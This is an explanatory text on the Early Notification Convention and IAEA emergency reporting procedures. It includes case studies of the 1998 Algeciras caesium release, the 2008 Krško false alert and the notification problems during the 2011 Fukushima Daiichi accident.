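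Specialists disagree about what the five nuclear-weapon states accepted. Moser treats notification of weapons accidents as "purely optional". He regrets this omission and attributes it to those states' unwillingness to put their military sector under international rules. In the same 2006 volume, the IAEA lawyers Rautenbach, Tonhauser and Wetherall write in a footnote that the five accepted an obligation to notify of "all accidents", which "implicitly includes military nuclear facilities".

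If "facilities" means military reactors and fuel plants, the lawyers are right and Moser agrees with them, since Article 1 covers these anyway. The disagreement is over weapons, and there Moser's reading fits the text better. Article 3 uses the word "may", and the Americans and the Chinese called their undertakings voluntary. The best argument for the other reading is a 1974 International Court of Justice ruling that France had bound itself by publicly stating that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the court looked for an intention to be bound, and a government that describes its promise as voluntary policy signals the opposite. Japan's expert said he hoped states would treat Article 3 as a genuine legal obligation, which suggests he knew it was not one.

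The promises to report accidents with nuclear weapons come from the five states that had declared nuclear arsenals in 1986. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, but none of the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database commits any of them to report an accident with those weapons. India's declaration calls for a duty on all states to report such accidents, but does not promise that India will report its own.

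### Who has joined

The Convention had 136 parties in early 2026, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Four are international organisations: the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. The other 132 are states, including all 31 countries with a working nuclear power station. Some of these countries ratified late, such as Belgium in 1999 and Iran in 2000. The latest to join, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, were Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan in 2025.

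Sixty-one members of the United Nations are not parties to the Convention, among them Ethiopia, Kenya and Nepal. Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, North Korea, Sierra Leone, Sudan and the Holy See (not a UN member) signed in 1986 or 1987 but never ratified. For most of these countries, not having joined matters little, because they have few nuclear facilities and a State Party must warn any state that its accident may affect, whether or not that state has joined.

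North Korea is the exception, because it has reactors, fuel plants and nuclear weapons. When it signed, it cited the urgency of nuclear safety and declared that it would apply the Convention provisionally, as Article 13 permits. The Dutch Treaty Database still lists that declaration, so on paper North Korea has promised to warn its neighbours of a reactor accident. The promise would not cover its weapons tests, which full members are not required to report either.

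## How a notification is made in practice

Control room operators work from a list of plant conditions that their company and regulator agreed on in advance, because they have no time to interpret Article 1 during an emergency. Each condition puts the emergency in a class, and the class determines whom they telephone. In a serious reactor accident, this procedure will usually settle whether to warn other countries long before any lawyer consults the Convention.

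Two IAEA documents cover the international arrangements. GSR Part 7, a 2015 safety standard jointly sponsored by 13 international organisations, sets 26 requirements for emergency preparedness. The *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication* (EPR-IEComm, 2020) explains how national authorities and the IAEA exchange messages.

### In the control room

GSR Part 7 has five emergency classes, which differ in where people need to act:

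| Class | Where the emergency calls for action |
|---|---|
| General emergency | On the site and among the public outside it |
| Site area emergency | On the site and in its immediate vicinity |
| Facility emergency | On the site only |
| Alert | In the plant, to assess the event and stop it getting worse |
| Other nuclear or radiological emergency | Anywhere, for example where someone has found a lost radioactive source |

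A general emergency does not require a release. In the American version of the system, operators declare one when two of the three barriers that hold radioactive material in have failed and the third has failed or may fail. The barriers are the metal cladding around the fuel, the cooling circuit and the containment building.

The hypothetical reactor that has lost its cooling is such a case. Its fuel will overheat, and venting the steam means deliberately opening the containment. The operators can foresee this and declare a general emergency while the containment is still sealed.

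American rules give operators 15 minutes to classify an emergency once the instruments show it, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. They must inform the federal regulator within an hour of the declaration. IAEA guidance also sets a 15-minute target for classification. These limits are a lesson of Three Mile Island, which showed that operators who wait for radiation readings lose the hours when a warning is most useful. The accident began at about 4 a.m., but the staff declared a site emergency only shortly before 7, when radiation alarms were sounding in the plant, and a general emergency about half an hour later.

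### The national authority's decision

The competent authority, not the operator, normally contacts the IAEA in Vienna. This authority is usually the nuclear regulator or a ministry. The IAEA's arrangements provide for an authority that sends messages about accidents at home, one that handles accidents abroad, and a national warning point that must be able to receive messages at any hour. One office may do all three jobs.

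The authority has to apply the test of radiological safety significance, which the Convention leaves undefined. GSR Part 7 comes close to defining it. It describes a significant transboundary release as one that may cause doses or contamination abroad above the criteria for protecting people, including those for restricting food and trade. The criteria are numbers:

- A projected dose of 100 millisieverts in the first seven days justifies evacuation or sheltering.
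- A thyroid dose of 50 millisieverts in the same period justifies iodine tablets.
- A dose of 10 millisieverts a year justifies restrictions on local food.
- A dose of 1 millisievert a year is the criterion for food in international trade.

In the hypothetical reactor accident, people across the border could receive 20 millisieverts in two days, well below the level for evacuation. But the whole-body figure includes only 4% of the thyroid dose. If a tenth of the 20 millisieverts came from iodine in the thyroid, the gland itself would receive 50 millisieverts. That is enough to justify iodine tablets, so the authority should notify.

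The leak at the iodine laboratory is still a borderline case. A one-year-old across the border would receive about 0.2 millisievert from the milk, a fifth of the trade criterion. The milk would contain about 100 becquerels a litre, and the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, sets its guideline for iodine-131 in traded food at almost exactly that level, 100 becquerels a kilogram. The European Union's pre-set limit for dairy produce after an accident is 500, and the IAEA's level for restricting food after a reactor accident is 1,000. These limits still differ by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of a hundred in 1986.

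In August 2008, a plant at Fleurus in Belgium that makes radioisotopes for hospitals released about 45 billion becquerels of iodine-131 through its chimney, and the Belgian authorities told people living nearby not to eat vegetables from their gardens.

GSR Part 7 also covers events outside the Convention. Its term "transnational emergency" includes a dangerous source that has gone missing and may have crossed a border, an accident that seriously disrupts international trade or travel, and an accident in which foreign nationals need protection. It also includes equipment faults that have caused or could cause severe injury and may exist in other countries, and events that cause great concern in more than one country over a perceived hazard, real or not. The last criterion is very broad, but Sweden's jammed switchboard in 1986 suggests why a neighbouring country would want a message even about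 a harmless event.

### Through USIE to other capitals

The authority then logs in to USIE, the IAEA's secure website for incidents and emergencies, and fills in a form. The agency opened USIE in 2011 to replace two older sites, one for messages under the Convention and one for ratings on the public severity scale. The form covers much the same information as Articles 2 and 5. An authority that cannot get online can telephone or send a fax.

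The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, founded in 2005, receives notifications and has officers on call around the clock. Stephani (2025), in *GSR Part 7, Preparedness and Response for a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency*, describes it as the global focal point for nuclear and radiological emergencies, whether caused by "accident, negligence or deliberate act".

Before forwarding a message, the centre checks that it is genuine, if necessary by calling the sender back on a number it already holds. A false report of a reactor accident could cause panic in several countries, so the IAEA gives the centre's contact details only to member states and relevant international organisations. This also keeps the lines free for real emergencies.

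The centre then publishes the message on USIE and alerts the contact points in other countries, which send any questions through the centre or directly to the sender. The agency can also ask the World Meteorological Organization's specialised centres to forecast where the radioactive cloud will travel. Since 2011 the agency has also had to give member states its own assessment of a severe accident, a task beyond the relay work described in Article 4.

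Affected countries can now share their measurements, which the Convention left out, through the International Radiation Monitoring Information System. The system collects data from national monitoring networks on one map, and participation is voluntary. The IAEA attaches the system's manual to the communication manual.

With the American time limits, the warning about the invented reactor would run as follows:

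| Time after loss of cooling | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Operators have declared a general emergency |
| 30 minutes | Local authorities know |
| 1 hour 15 minutes | The national regulator knows |
| 6 hours | Venting begins |
| 7 hours 40 minutes | The cloud reaches the border |

These are the latest permitted times for the first three steps. If the national authority and the centre then took two hours in total, the neighbouring capital would still have almost four and a half hours before the cloud arrived, enough to hand out iodine tablets near the border and bring cows indoors. Neighbours with a direct line under an Article 9 agreement could have more time. The system is therefore fast enough, provided that the operators recognise the accident and the government is willing to report it.

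### Which of these rules are binding

Only the Convention binds its parties under treaty law. IAEA safety standards such as GSR Part 7 bind the agency in its own work and states in projects that the agency assists. Although the requirements use "shall" throughout, outside those cases they have legal force only where a government has written them into its own law, as many have done in part. EPR-IEComm is guidance that states have no legal obligation to follow.

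The emergency classes still change a government's position under the Convention. A general emergency by definition calls for measures to protect the public outside the plant, which is close to the trigger that Austria, Italy and Switzerland unsuccessfully proposed in 1986. A government that declares one near a border will find it hard to claim that the accident could have no significance next door while it is evacuating its own villages. It could avoid the contradiction by not declaring the emergency, but then its own people would go without protection too.

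The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (version dated 17 June 2025) proposes a first revision of the standard, GSR Part 7, and lists six committees to review it, including the one for nuclear security guidance.

### The scale for the public

Newspapers usually report a nuclear accident by its level on INES, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Level 0 is for events with no safety significance.

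Emergency classes and INES levels are easily confused but serve different purposes. Operators choose an emergency class within minutes, based on what they fear may happen, so that people can act. National officials later rate the event on INES according to what happened, and may change the rating as they learn more. The INES manual warns against using the scale to decide on emergency measures.

An accident's level on the International Nuclear Event Scale also reflects damage inside the plant and the failure of safety systems, so it does not measure the danger to other countries. Three Mile Island is rated 5 because its core melted, although its release was small. The 1957 explosion in the Urals is rated 6, and the Fleurus leak was rated 3.

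Countries that use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale are encouraged to tell the IAEA within 24 hours about events at level 2 or above, and about lower-level events that attract international attention. This reporting is voluntary, and a day is far too long to wait for a warning, but through it the IAEA learns of events that would never qualify for notification under Article 1.

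### About four events a week

The centre learns of about 200 events in a typical year. Most do not involve power reactors. They include lost or stolen radioactive sources, industrial radiographers who receive too high a dose, and contaminated metal found by scrap dealers. Earthquakes near nuclear plants also count, even if they do no damage. Competent authorities report some of the events. The centre finds out about others from seismic alerts or the press, and asks the country concerned what happened.

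Hardly any reported events involve a release that crosses a border, and fewer still involve one that matters in the country it reaches. A system designed for accidents the size of Chernobyl is therefore used almost entirely for small ones. This is probably useful, because if officials used the IAEA's Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE) only for disasters, most would have no practice with it when one happened, and might find that they had forgotten their passwords or that contact numbers were out of date.

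### Rehearsals

The agency also tests the system through exercises known as ConvEx, which have three levels. The simplest exercises check whether national contact points answer. Middle-level exercises test particular tasks, such as filling in the forms or asking for assistance. The highest level, ConvEx-3, takes place every three to five years, when one country simulates a severe emergency and dozens of others respond as if it were real.

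| Date | Host | Scenario | Countries taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | Romania | Accident at the Cernavodă nuclear plant | 62 |
| July 2008 | Mexico | Accident at the Laguna Verde nuclear plant | About 75 |
| November 2013 | Morocco | Terrorist attacks with radioactive material | About 60 |
| June 2017 | Hungary | Accident at the Paks nuclear plant | More than 80 |
| October 2021 | United Arab Emirates | Accident at the Barakah nuclear plant | More than 70 |
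| June 2025 | Romania | Accident at the Cernavodă nuclear plant | More than 75 |

The latest exercise returned to the plant used in 2005 and lasted 36 hours. Its organisers focused on whether Romania, Bulgaria and Moldova could co-ordinate their protective measures. Co-ordination was already a problem in 1986, when countries set different limits for radioactivity in milk. If one government tells people to stay indoors and another tells people at the same distance from the reactor that there is nothing to worry about, the public will soon stop believing either government.

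A day and a half is also short compared with a real accident such as Chernobyl, which released radioactive material for about ten days. In an accident that long, an emergency centre would have to work through several shift changes and correct its figures many times.

A more basic limitation of the ConvEx exercises is that the host country volunteers. Its government has agreed to simulate an accident, the participants know the date, and sending the first message does not damage anyone's reputation or export contracts. The exercises can show that a notification form reaches its recipients, but they cannot test whether a government would be reluctant to report a real accident, as the Politburo was after Chernobyl.

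### Who pays for the centre

The centre is funded from the IAEA's regular budget, to which every member state contributes an assessed share, and from voluntary contributions. The United States has the largest share, about a quarter, so late US payments can leave the agency short of money. Emergency work is a small part of the budget, but the agency cannot easily postpone it when money is late, because trained staff must be on call every night.

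Under the IAEA's statute, a member whose arrears reach two years' contributions loses its vote, unless the General Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. The IAEA must still warn that member of a nuclear accident, because Article 4 of the Convention makes no exception for members in arrears.

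## Two small events: the Algeciras caesium release (1998) and the Krško alert (2008)

An exercise begins with a host government that has the facts and the right form, but a real event can begin without either. In 1998 a steelworks at Algeciras, in southern Spain, released caesium-137, and filters in other countries collected it a week before the Spanish authorities heard about the release. In 2008 the nuclear power station at Krško, in Slovenia, had a minor leak. The regulator reported it on the wrong form, and the European Commission alerted the whole European Union. Neither event seems to have injured anyone, and the Convention probably did not require notification of either.

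### A capsule in the scrap

Hospitals and factories use sealed capsules of caesium-137 for radiotherapy and industrial gauges. Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its activity, so a capsule that nobody disposes of properly can still be radioactive when it turns up in scrap metal decades later. The Acerinox steelworks at Los Barrios, near Algeciras, had radiation detectors at its gates, although no law required them. The detector on the harbour side, where foreign scrap came in, was out of service from 25 May to 2 June 1998. Kindelán, the president of Spain's nuclear regulator, explained this to a parliamentary committee on 30 June, according to the record of the lower house (Congreso de los Diputados, 1998).

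Between 3 and 5 a.m. on 30 May, a furnace at the plant melted a caesium capsule. Unlike cobalt, caesium leaves molten steel as vapour and settles on the dust in the fumes. The plant's filters trapped some of it, and the rest went up the chimney. Working at an American government laboratory, Vogt, Pobanz and colleagues (1999) reconstructed the plume's path in *ARAC Modeling of the Algeciras, Spain Steel Mill CS-137 Release*. The plume drifted east over the Mediterranean, turned north into central Europe and split at the Alps.

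*Cesium-137 in air late after the Chernobyl reactor accident* (Papastefanou, Manolopoulou and colleagues, 2005) is the source of most of the readings below, and Kindelán reported the one from Madrid. The readings are in microbecquerels (millionths of a becquerel) per cubic metre of air. By the 1990s the usual level in Thessaloniki was below 1.

| Place | Sampling period | Caesium-137 |
|---|---|---|
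| Southern France | Around 2 June | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Palomares, south-east Spain | About eight days | 1,400 to 1,800 |
| Fribourg, Switzerland | 26 May to 8 June | 150 |
| Thessaloniki, Greece | 24 hours from 3 June | 88 |
| Madrid | One to two weeks | 4 |

Even the highest of these levels was harmless. Someone who breathed the air of southern France for a week would have taken in less than a third of a becquerel, and the human body naturally contains several thousand becquerels of radioactive potassium. The air in Thessaloniki held about 22,000 times as much caesium at the peak in May 1986 as it did on 3 June 1998.

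The Swiss government announced on 9 June that its network had found levels up to 1,000 times background. Kindelán explained to the deputies that this meant 1,000 times the usual trace of caesium, and that total radiation had not risen noticeably.

The long sampling periods also caused confusion about dates. A filter that runs for two weeks gives one average and does not show which day the caesium arrived. If the plume crossed Fribourg in two days, the air on those days held roughly 1,000 microbecquerels, not 150. In a European Parliament member's question to the European Commission, *Radioactive gas emission from the Acerinox factory, Cadiz, Spain* (Bloch von Blottnitz, 1998) dated the first foreign detections to 25 May, five days before the furnace melted the capsule. That date was probably the start of a sampling period.

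The size of the release remains uncertain. The Spanish regulator recovered about 0.15 trillion becquerels in dust and estimated that between 0.3 and 3 trillion had escaped. Vogt and colleagues first estimated about 4 trillion, which fitted the first 24 readings, then lowered the figure to 1.85 trillion once they had 100. Chernobyl released about 46,000 times that amount of caesium-137. The Vogt team's model came within a factor of two of the measured concentrations in 44% of cases and within a factor of ten in 84%.

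### Thirteen days to a warning

| Date in 1998 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 May | The furnace melts the capsule |
| 1 to 2 June | Caesium rises and peaks at Ispra, a research centre in northern Italy |
| 2 June | An empty lorry sets off a working detector at the steelworks |
| 5 June | Acerinox stops the furnace |
| 9 June | Acerinox informs the regulator, and Switzerland announces its unexplained readings |
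| 11 June, about 8 p.m. | The IAEA passes French readings to the regulator in Madrid |
| 12 June | Spain informs other countries, and the IAEA issues a bulletin |

Vogt and colleagues date the company's call to 10 June, but Kindelán and a 2013 article in the magazine of the regulator, the Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear, give 9 June.

Spain could not have reported the release during the first three of the 13 days, because nobody at the plant knew that anything was wrong. For the next seven days the company suspected a problem but did not tell the authorities. Kindelán told the committee that Acerinox had wanted confirmation and a first assessment before contacting them. Gorbachev had given much the same reason for the Soviet delay in 1986. Meanwhile the furnace ran until 5 June, and six lorries carried dust from the plant to two waste and metal-processing sites. Kindelán thought that only one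 lorry would have left if the company had called within a day.

Acerinox had no clear duty to notify the authorities. It was an ordinary steelworks without a licence for radioactive material, and according to Kindelán the law did not oblige it to check its scrap or report what it found unless it had broken general environmental rules. The Convention binds states, so to meet their obligations governments need domestic rules that require companies to report. Spain had such rules for nuclear power stations but not for scrap yards.

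The regulator was responsible for the last three days of the delay. It sent an inspector to Algeciras but did not tell its own emergency room that there might be an emergency. When the IAEA forwarded the French readings on the evening of 11 June, the duty officers checked Spain's automatic stations and found nothing abnormal. During the night a centre in Cádiz rang to ask whether something was happening, and the officers replied that they knew of nothing. The technical staff did not connect the French caesium with the contaminated furnace until the next morning. They then sent about a hundred faxes.

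The automatic stations were working, but Gil, in *The Spanish System for the Radiological Surveillance and Control of Scrap*, a paper from the regulator, explains that they could detect any level that threatened health but not one as low as this. The laboratories that found the caesium had drawn large volumes of air through filters and analysed the filters days later, as others did when ruthenium-106 appeared over Europe in 2017. In Spain, as in Sweden in 1986, a useful measurement came from a place with a nuclear history. The clearest Spanish reading was from Palomares, where an American bomber had scattered plutonium in 1966.

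The usual order of notification was therefore reversed. France told the IAEA about caesium of unknown origin, which no article of the Convention required, and the IAEA asked the countries that might know more. This worked only because the steelworks had already reported. *Source reconstruction of an accidental radionuclide release at European scale* (2007) describes a later attempt to locate the source from the measurements. The modellers could recover the timing, but a full reconstruction in three dimensions was "out of reach with the available observations". Without the company's call, the origin might have remained unknown. Of the 24 melted caesium sources that Kindelán's staff had counted worldwide since 1983, nine were never traced or sized.

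Some experts doubted the connection at the time. An Austrian colleague faxed Kindelán to say that the caesium in France and Italy could not have come from Algeciras, and Kindelán received conflicting wind data from different institutes. He told the committee that the question might never be settled and that Spain had to act as if Algeciras were the cause. Later modelling mostly supports the connection, although Vogt and colleagues could not explain why a station in the Balearic Islands, directly in the path of their modelled plume, had detected nothing.

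Spain had a good argument that Article 1 of the Convention did not require it to notify anyone. A steelworks is not on the article's list of facilities, though the capsule might be covered under the "disposal" of radioisotopes. More importantly, the doses abroad were far too small to be of radiological safety significance. The warning still mattered because authorities in several countries were searching for a source they could not identify and had no way of knowing whether more caesium was coming.

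### The wrong form at Krško

Krško is a single-reactor plant in south-eastern Slovenia that also supplies Croatia. On 4 June 2008 it had been running at full power for 210 days when the crew noticed at 15.07 that the reactor was losing cooling water. NEK's *Information on unusual event* (2008), the operator's account, puts the leak at about 3 cubic metres an hour, above the limit that requires a shutdown. At 15.56 the crew declared an "unusual event", the lowest of Slovenia's four emergency levels. They began to reduce power at 16.50 and disconnected the plant from the grid at 19.31. Dalton (2008), in *Provisional Level 0 INES Rating For Incident At Slovenia's Krsko*, gives 20.10 as the time of shutdown. No radioactive material left the site.

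The operators had followed procedure in handling the leak. The trouble began when the regulator, the Slovenian Nuclear Safety Administration, notified ECURIE, the European Union's early notification system for radiological emergencies. The European Commission (2008) recorded receiving an "alert message" at 17.38, an hour and 42 minutes after the crew declared the event. The Commission passed the alert to all 27 member states and issued a press release that placed the plant in the wrong part of Slovenia.

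World Nuclear News' *'Mistakes' in incident reporting trigger media frenzy* reports that the regulator seems to have used the wrong ECURIE form, which made a contained leak look like a radiological alert. A second mistake understated the leak. According to Digges (2008), writing for the environmental group Bellona, officials in Austria, Italy and Hungary said they had been told it was only an exercise. Countries a thousand kilometres away thus received a more serious version of the news than the closest neighbours did.

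Accounts differ on who added the word "exercise". A news report on the blog AtomWatch (2008) blames the Slovenian authorities, while Nuclear Engineering International's *Krsko coolant concern* attributes it to the Commission's message. The first account is more likely, because Slovenia's environment minister, Janez Podobnik, said that his country's nuclear safety agency had used the wrong form and called it "genuine human error".

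Within hours the alert was news across Europe. DW's *EU Issues Alert After Incident at Slovenian Nuclear Plant* (2008) reported the shutdown the same day and said there had been no discharge. Its follow-up, *Nuclear Alert* (2008), described alarm "across the bloc". Podobnik apologised the next day to the other environment ministers, who were meeting in Luxembourg. Italy considered the matter closed, but Austria, whose government opposed nuclear power, did not. Its environment minister, Josef Pröll, wanted to know why neighbouring countries had been misinformed. Agence Europe's *Ljubljana apologies for "confusion" over nuclear alert after Krsko plant incident* (2008) reported that Slovenia still insisted that the event itself was minor, a view supported by its provisional INES rating of 0.

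The regulator had also informed the IAEA, and that message caused no trouble. In AtomWatch's *IAEA monitors Slovenia nuclear plant after alert* (2008), the agency describes an "unusual event" at the lowest emergency level, with no release to the environment, which made it clear that no action was needed.

### What triggers ECURIE

ECURIE stands for European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange. Its legal basis is Council Decision 87/600/Euratom, which the member states adopted in December 1987. The Decision uses the Convention's list of facilities and likewise requires the first message "forthwith" and the details "promptly", but its duty to notify begins when a member state decides to take "measures of a widespread nature" to protect its own population in a radiological emergency. The emergency may be an accident with a significant actual or likely release, or the detection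 of radioactivity that is likely to harm public health, including radioactivity from abroad.

This is close to the proposal that Austria, Italy and Switzerland failed to get into the Convention in August 1986. It replaces a judgement about doses in another country with a fact about the government's own conduct, which outsiders can check.

| Question | Convention | Decision 87/600/Euratom |
|---|---|---|
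| What triggers the duty? | A release that could matter for another state's radiological safety | The state's decision to protect its own population |
| Must a state report harmful fallout from abroad? | No | Yes, if it takes widespread protective measures |
| Must countries that receive a warning report their own readings? | No | Yes, to the Commission |
| Did Algeciras qualify? | Probably not | No, since no country took widespread measures |
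| Did Krško qualify? | No, since no release was likely | No, for the same reason, and nobody took measures |

The ECURIE trigger has a gap that the Convention covers. If a reactor stands near a border and the wind is blowing outwards, the government may see no need to shelter its own people. The Decision then does not oblige it to warn the neighbouring country, although the cloud is heading there, but the Convention does. A government that delays an evacuation also delays its duty under the Decision. Being bound by both instruments mostly solves the problem for EU members, because the cases that one leaves out usually fall under the other.

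Neither instrument required a message about Krško, but Slovenia was not wrong to send one. An EU spokesman told DW that member states used ECURIE often and that the Commission seldom judged a warning serious enough to send to everyone, so most ECURIE messages must be about small events. Slovenia's mistake was to send its message as an alert.

### Late warnings and false alarms

Algeciras was the more expensive of the two events. The regulator's magazine puts the clean-up at about €26 million. Most of that expense came from melting the capsule and would not have been avoided by an earlier call, but the delay added contaminated lorries and waste sites to the clean-up. The Krško alert led to a day of alarming headlines, a ministerial apology and the loss of some of Austria's goodwill.

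In a serious accident the gap would be much larger. If a warning came late, the neighbour would miss the hours in which iodine tablets and closed windows work best, whereas a false alarm would lead to some unnecessary tablets and a day with the cows indoors. If L is the loss from a missing warning when the accident is real, F the loss from a false alarm and p the probability that the accident is real, a warning is worth sending when p × L > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + L). If a missing warning does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is about 2%. Warnings sent at that threshold would be justified even though about 49 in 50 would be false alarms.

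The figure of 50 is only an illustration, and the formula leaves out who bears each loss. The neighbour is harmed when no warning comes, while much of the embarrassment of a false alarm falls on the sender. A minister who thinks only of the apology in Luxembourg will therefore set the threshold far too high. Repeated false alarms also raise F over time, because people stop acting on them.

It is harder to show that embarrassment makes governments warn less. The best evidence in these two cases comes from Spain. On 12 June 1998 the regulator published a note that mentioned caesium readings in Madrid, Almería and Tarragona, and about two hours later it published another that left out Madrid. Deputies suspected that the regulator was hiding a plume over Spanish territory. The Madrid reading was tiny, and the Tarragona reading turned out to be wrong. Kindelán told the committee that his staff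 had perhaps been imprudent to release everything they knew before weighing what it meant, and that complex matters are sometimes better thought through before anyone speaks. He is only one regulator, but he did conclude from a mistake that more caution was needed, and a neighbouring country downwind would not want that caution to delay the first warning.

Slovenia offers weak evidence the other way. Krško had another coolant leak in October 2023, and although it was within operating limits, staff shut the reactor down as a precaution. The Slovenian Nuclear Safety Administration announced this publicly in *Krško nuclear power plant shut down, location of the leak identified* (2023). But that was 15 years after the apology, and posting a notice on a website is easier than alerting 27 governments.

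Spain's scrap industry offers better evidence that people will keep reporting small things. In November 1999 ministries, the regulator, the national waste company and industry associations signed a voluntary protocol under which steelworks check their scrap and tell the regulator at once if they find contamination. More than 50 companies joined, although they pay most of the costs. By 2012 they had reported around 1,500 contaminated items and caught 212 radioactive sources. Eleven more sources got past the detectors and were melted. Most of the reports concerned objects that posed little danger, such as old lightning rods and smoke detectors, but the companies kept reporting them.

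## Fukushima Daiichi, 2011: notification during a severe accident

The events at Algeciras and Krško posed very little danger. The accident at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast, was the worst since Chernobyl. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the station off from the grid, and 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded its emergency generators. Three reactors lost their cooling, and their fuel melted over the next few days.

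Japan notified the IAEA of problems at the plant about three hours after the tsunami. For weeks afterwards, other governments complained that they were receiving too little information, too late. Japan's main defence, that the plant had lost its power and instruments, answers some of these complaints but not all.

### The first day

Japanese law has two grades of accident report. Under Article 10 of the Nuclear Emergency Act, an operator must report a "specific event", such as the loss of all alternating-current power. Article 15 covers a full nuclear emergency, such as the failure of emergency cooling. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), telephoned its Article 10 report to the national regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), six minutes after the tsunami struck. It sent faxes to the industry ministry, the governor and the mayors of the two towns that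 host the plant. It could not reach a third town, Namie, by fax, telephone or satellite phone, and its staff went there in person on 13 March.

The times below come from the IAEA's five-volume 2015 study, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, and from its June 2011 report to its Board of Governors.

| Japanese time, 11 March | UTC | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:46 | 05:46 | The earthquake strikes |
| 15:36 | 06:36 | The tsunami floods the plant |
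| 15:42 | 06:42 | TEPCO telephones NISA; the IAEA's seismic specialist alerts its duty manager |
| 16:21 | 07:21 | The IAEA reaches NISA |
| 16:45 | 07:45 | TEPCO reports that it cannot inject cooling water into Units 1 and 2 |
| 17:06 | 08:06 | The IAEA posts its first message to other countries |
| 17:45 | 08:45 | NISA's first form reaches Vienna and mentions only the Onagawa plant |
| 18:39 | 09:39 | The IAEA asks weather centres to model a release from Fukushima Daiichi |
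| 18:45 | 09:45 | NISA's second form mentions Fukushima Daiichi |

The IAEA made the first contact, because its own earthquake specialists had warned that four nuclear plants might be damaged. Its first message to other countries was probably based on that telephone call, since no form from NISA had arrived yet. The first form to arrive left out Fukushima Daiichi, although NISA had known for two hours that the plant had lost its power and for one hour that the operators could not cool two reactors. Under IAEA standards, the loss of core cooling alone justified declaring a general emergency.

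The IAEA posted its first message on the website that USIE replaced that summer and asked every country to confirm reading it. Many did not, and staff had to telephone them. Buglova, who then headed the centre, writes in *IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre* that it faxed the Japanese ministry at 10:39 UTC to ask for details, including whether Japan had declared an emergency class. The first status report for other governments, one page long, went out that evening, Vienna time.

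This delay probably did no harm to any neighbouring country. Busan, on the South Korean coast, is about 1,100 kilometres from the plant, and a cloud moving straight towards it at 5 metres a second would have taken two and a half days to arrive.

### What Japan did not know and what it did not send

Within 15 minutes of the flood, the control rooms of Units 1, 2 and 4 had also lost battery power, and with it their lights and monitoring instruments. Operators later restored some readings, but not all of them were correct. At 22:10 the plant reported that water still covered the fuel in Unit 1. The level had already fallen below the top of the fuel, but the gauge was wrong because it was not designed for such conditions. The IAEA then told the public, citing the Japanese government, that the water in all three reactors was above the fuel.

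The Japanese government was confused as well. Prime Minister Naoto Kan could not get consistent answers from TEPCO about when it would vent Unit 1, so he flew to the plant on 12 March. That evening his office, unaware that seawater injection had already begun, told the plant to hold off because he had not approved it. The government could not have given the IAEA a reliable account of the reactors. Article 5 of the Convention allows for this by requiring only information "as then available".

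Some of the failures were unrelated to the flood. Much of what the IAEA first received was press releases in Japanese from the prime minister's office, which the IAEA had to get translated, although the agreed working language was English. The Nuclear Emergency Response Headquarters, which ran the national response, was giving the Japanese public information that other countries needed. At first none of it went to the IAEA, because Japan had never named the headquarters as a contact point under the Convention. The health ministry was not a contact point either. According to the 2015 study, NISA also did not seem familiar enough with the reporting arrangements.

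These were failures of preparation, and a better list of contacts under Article 7 would have prevented some of them. Japan had named four ministries and agencies, but the people making the decisions worked elsewhere.

### Complaints about thin data

Communication with NISA remained difficult for the first week. The IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, travelled to Tokyo on 17 March, partly to press for timely official information. Kan promised him the highest level of transparency. The IAEA also posted liaison officers in Tokyo, and according to its 2015 study, they and the visit improved communication.

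The time the IAEA took to report two explosions is a rough sign that news was already travelling faster before Amano arrived. The *Interim Report* of the Japanese government's Investigation Committee says hydrogen exploded in Unit 1 at 15:36 on 12 March and in Unit 3 at 11:01 on 14 March. The IAEA sent an update on the first explosion to all its contact points just over three hours later, and confirmed the second after 44 minutes.

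Data on the spent fuel pools, the deep tanks where used fuel cools after leaving a reactor, improved more slowly. The pool at Unit 4 held an entire reactor core. According to the UN, an IAEA official told reporters on 18 March, a week into the accident, that "reliable validated information" on the pools' water levels and temperatures was still missing.

This gap affected foreigners in Japan. American officials feared that the Unit 4 pool had run dry, and on 16 March their government advised US citizens to leave the area within 50 miles (80 kilometres) of the plant. Japan's own evacuation and sheltering zones extended no more than 30 kilometres. Later analysis showed that the pool had not run dry, and that the explosion in Unit 4 came from gas that had flowed back from Unit 3. A study for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation concluded that Japan and the United States had not co-ordinated smoothly.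 Other governments' advice to their citizens varied, and at least seven provided aircraft for those who wanted to leave. The IAEA's 2015 study attributes the differences partly to a lack of information. But when the IAEA and its partner organisations asked governments for the technical basis of their advice, none supplied it, so better data from Tokyo might not have produced agreement.

Other countries also supplied measurements. The first arrived in Vienna through official channels on 22 March, and 37 countries eventually sent some. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban also contributed data from its stations, which detected the fallout across the northern hemisphere. Its data helped to confirm that contamination was far lower outside Japan than inside.

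### From level 5 to level 7

On 18 March NISA rated the accidents at Units 1 to 3 at level 5 on INES, the public severity scale. On 12 April it raised the rating for the whole site to 7, the same as Chernobyl. Many people abroad saw this as an admission that Japan had played down the accident for a month. The head of France's nuclear regulator had said publicly on 15 March that the accident was already level 6.

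NISA replied that the accident had not become worse. The first ratings were based on the damage to the reactors, and the new one on the total release, which NISA had needed time to estimate. The two official estimates were equivalent to 370,000 and 630,000 trillion becquerels of iodine-131, roughly a tenth of the Chernobyl release. Both were far above the level 7 threshold of a few tens of thousands of trillion becquerels.

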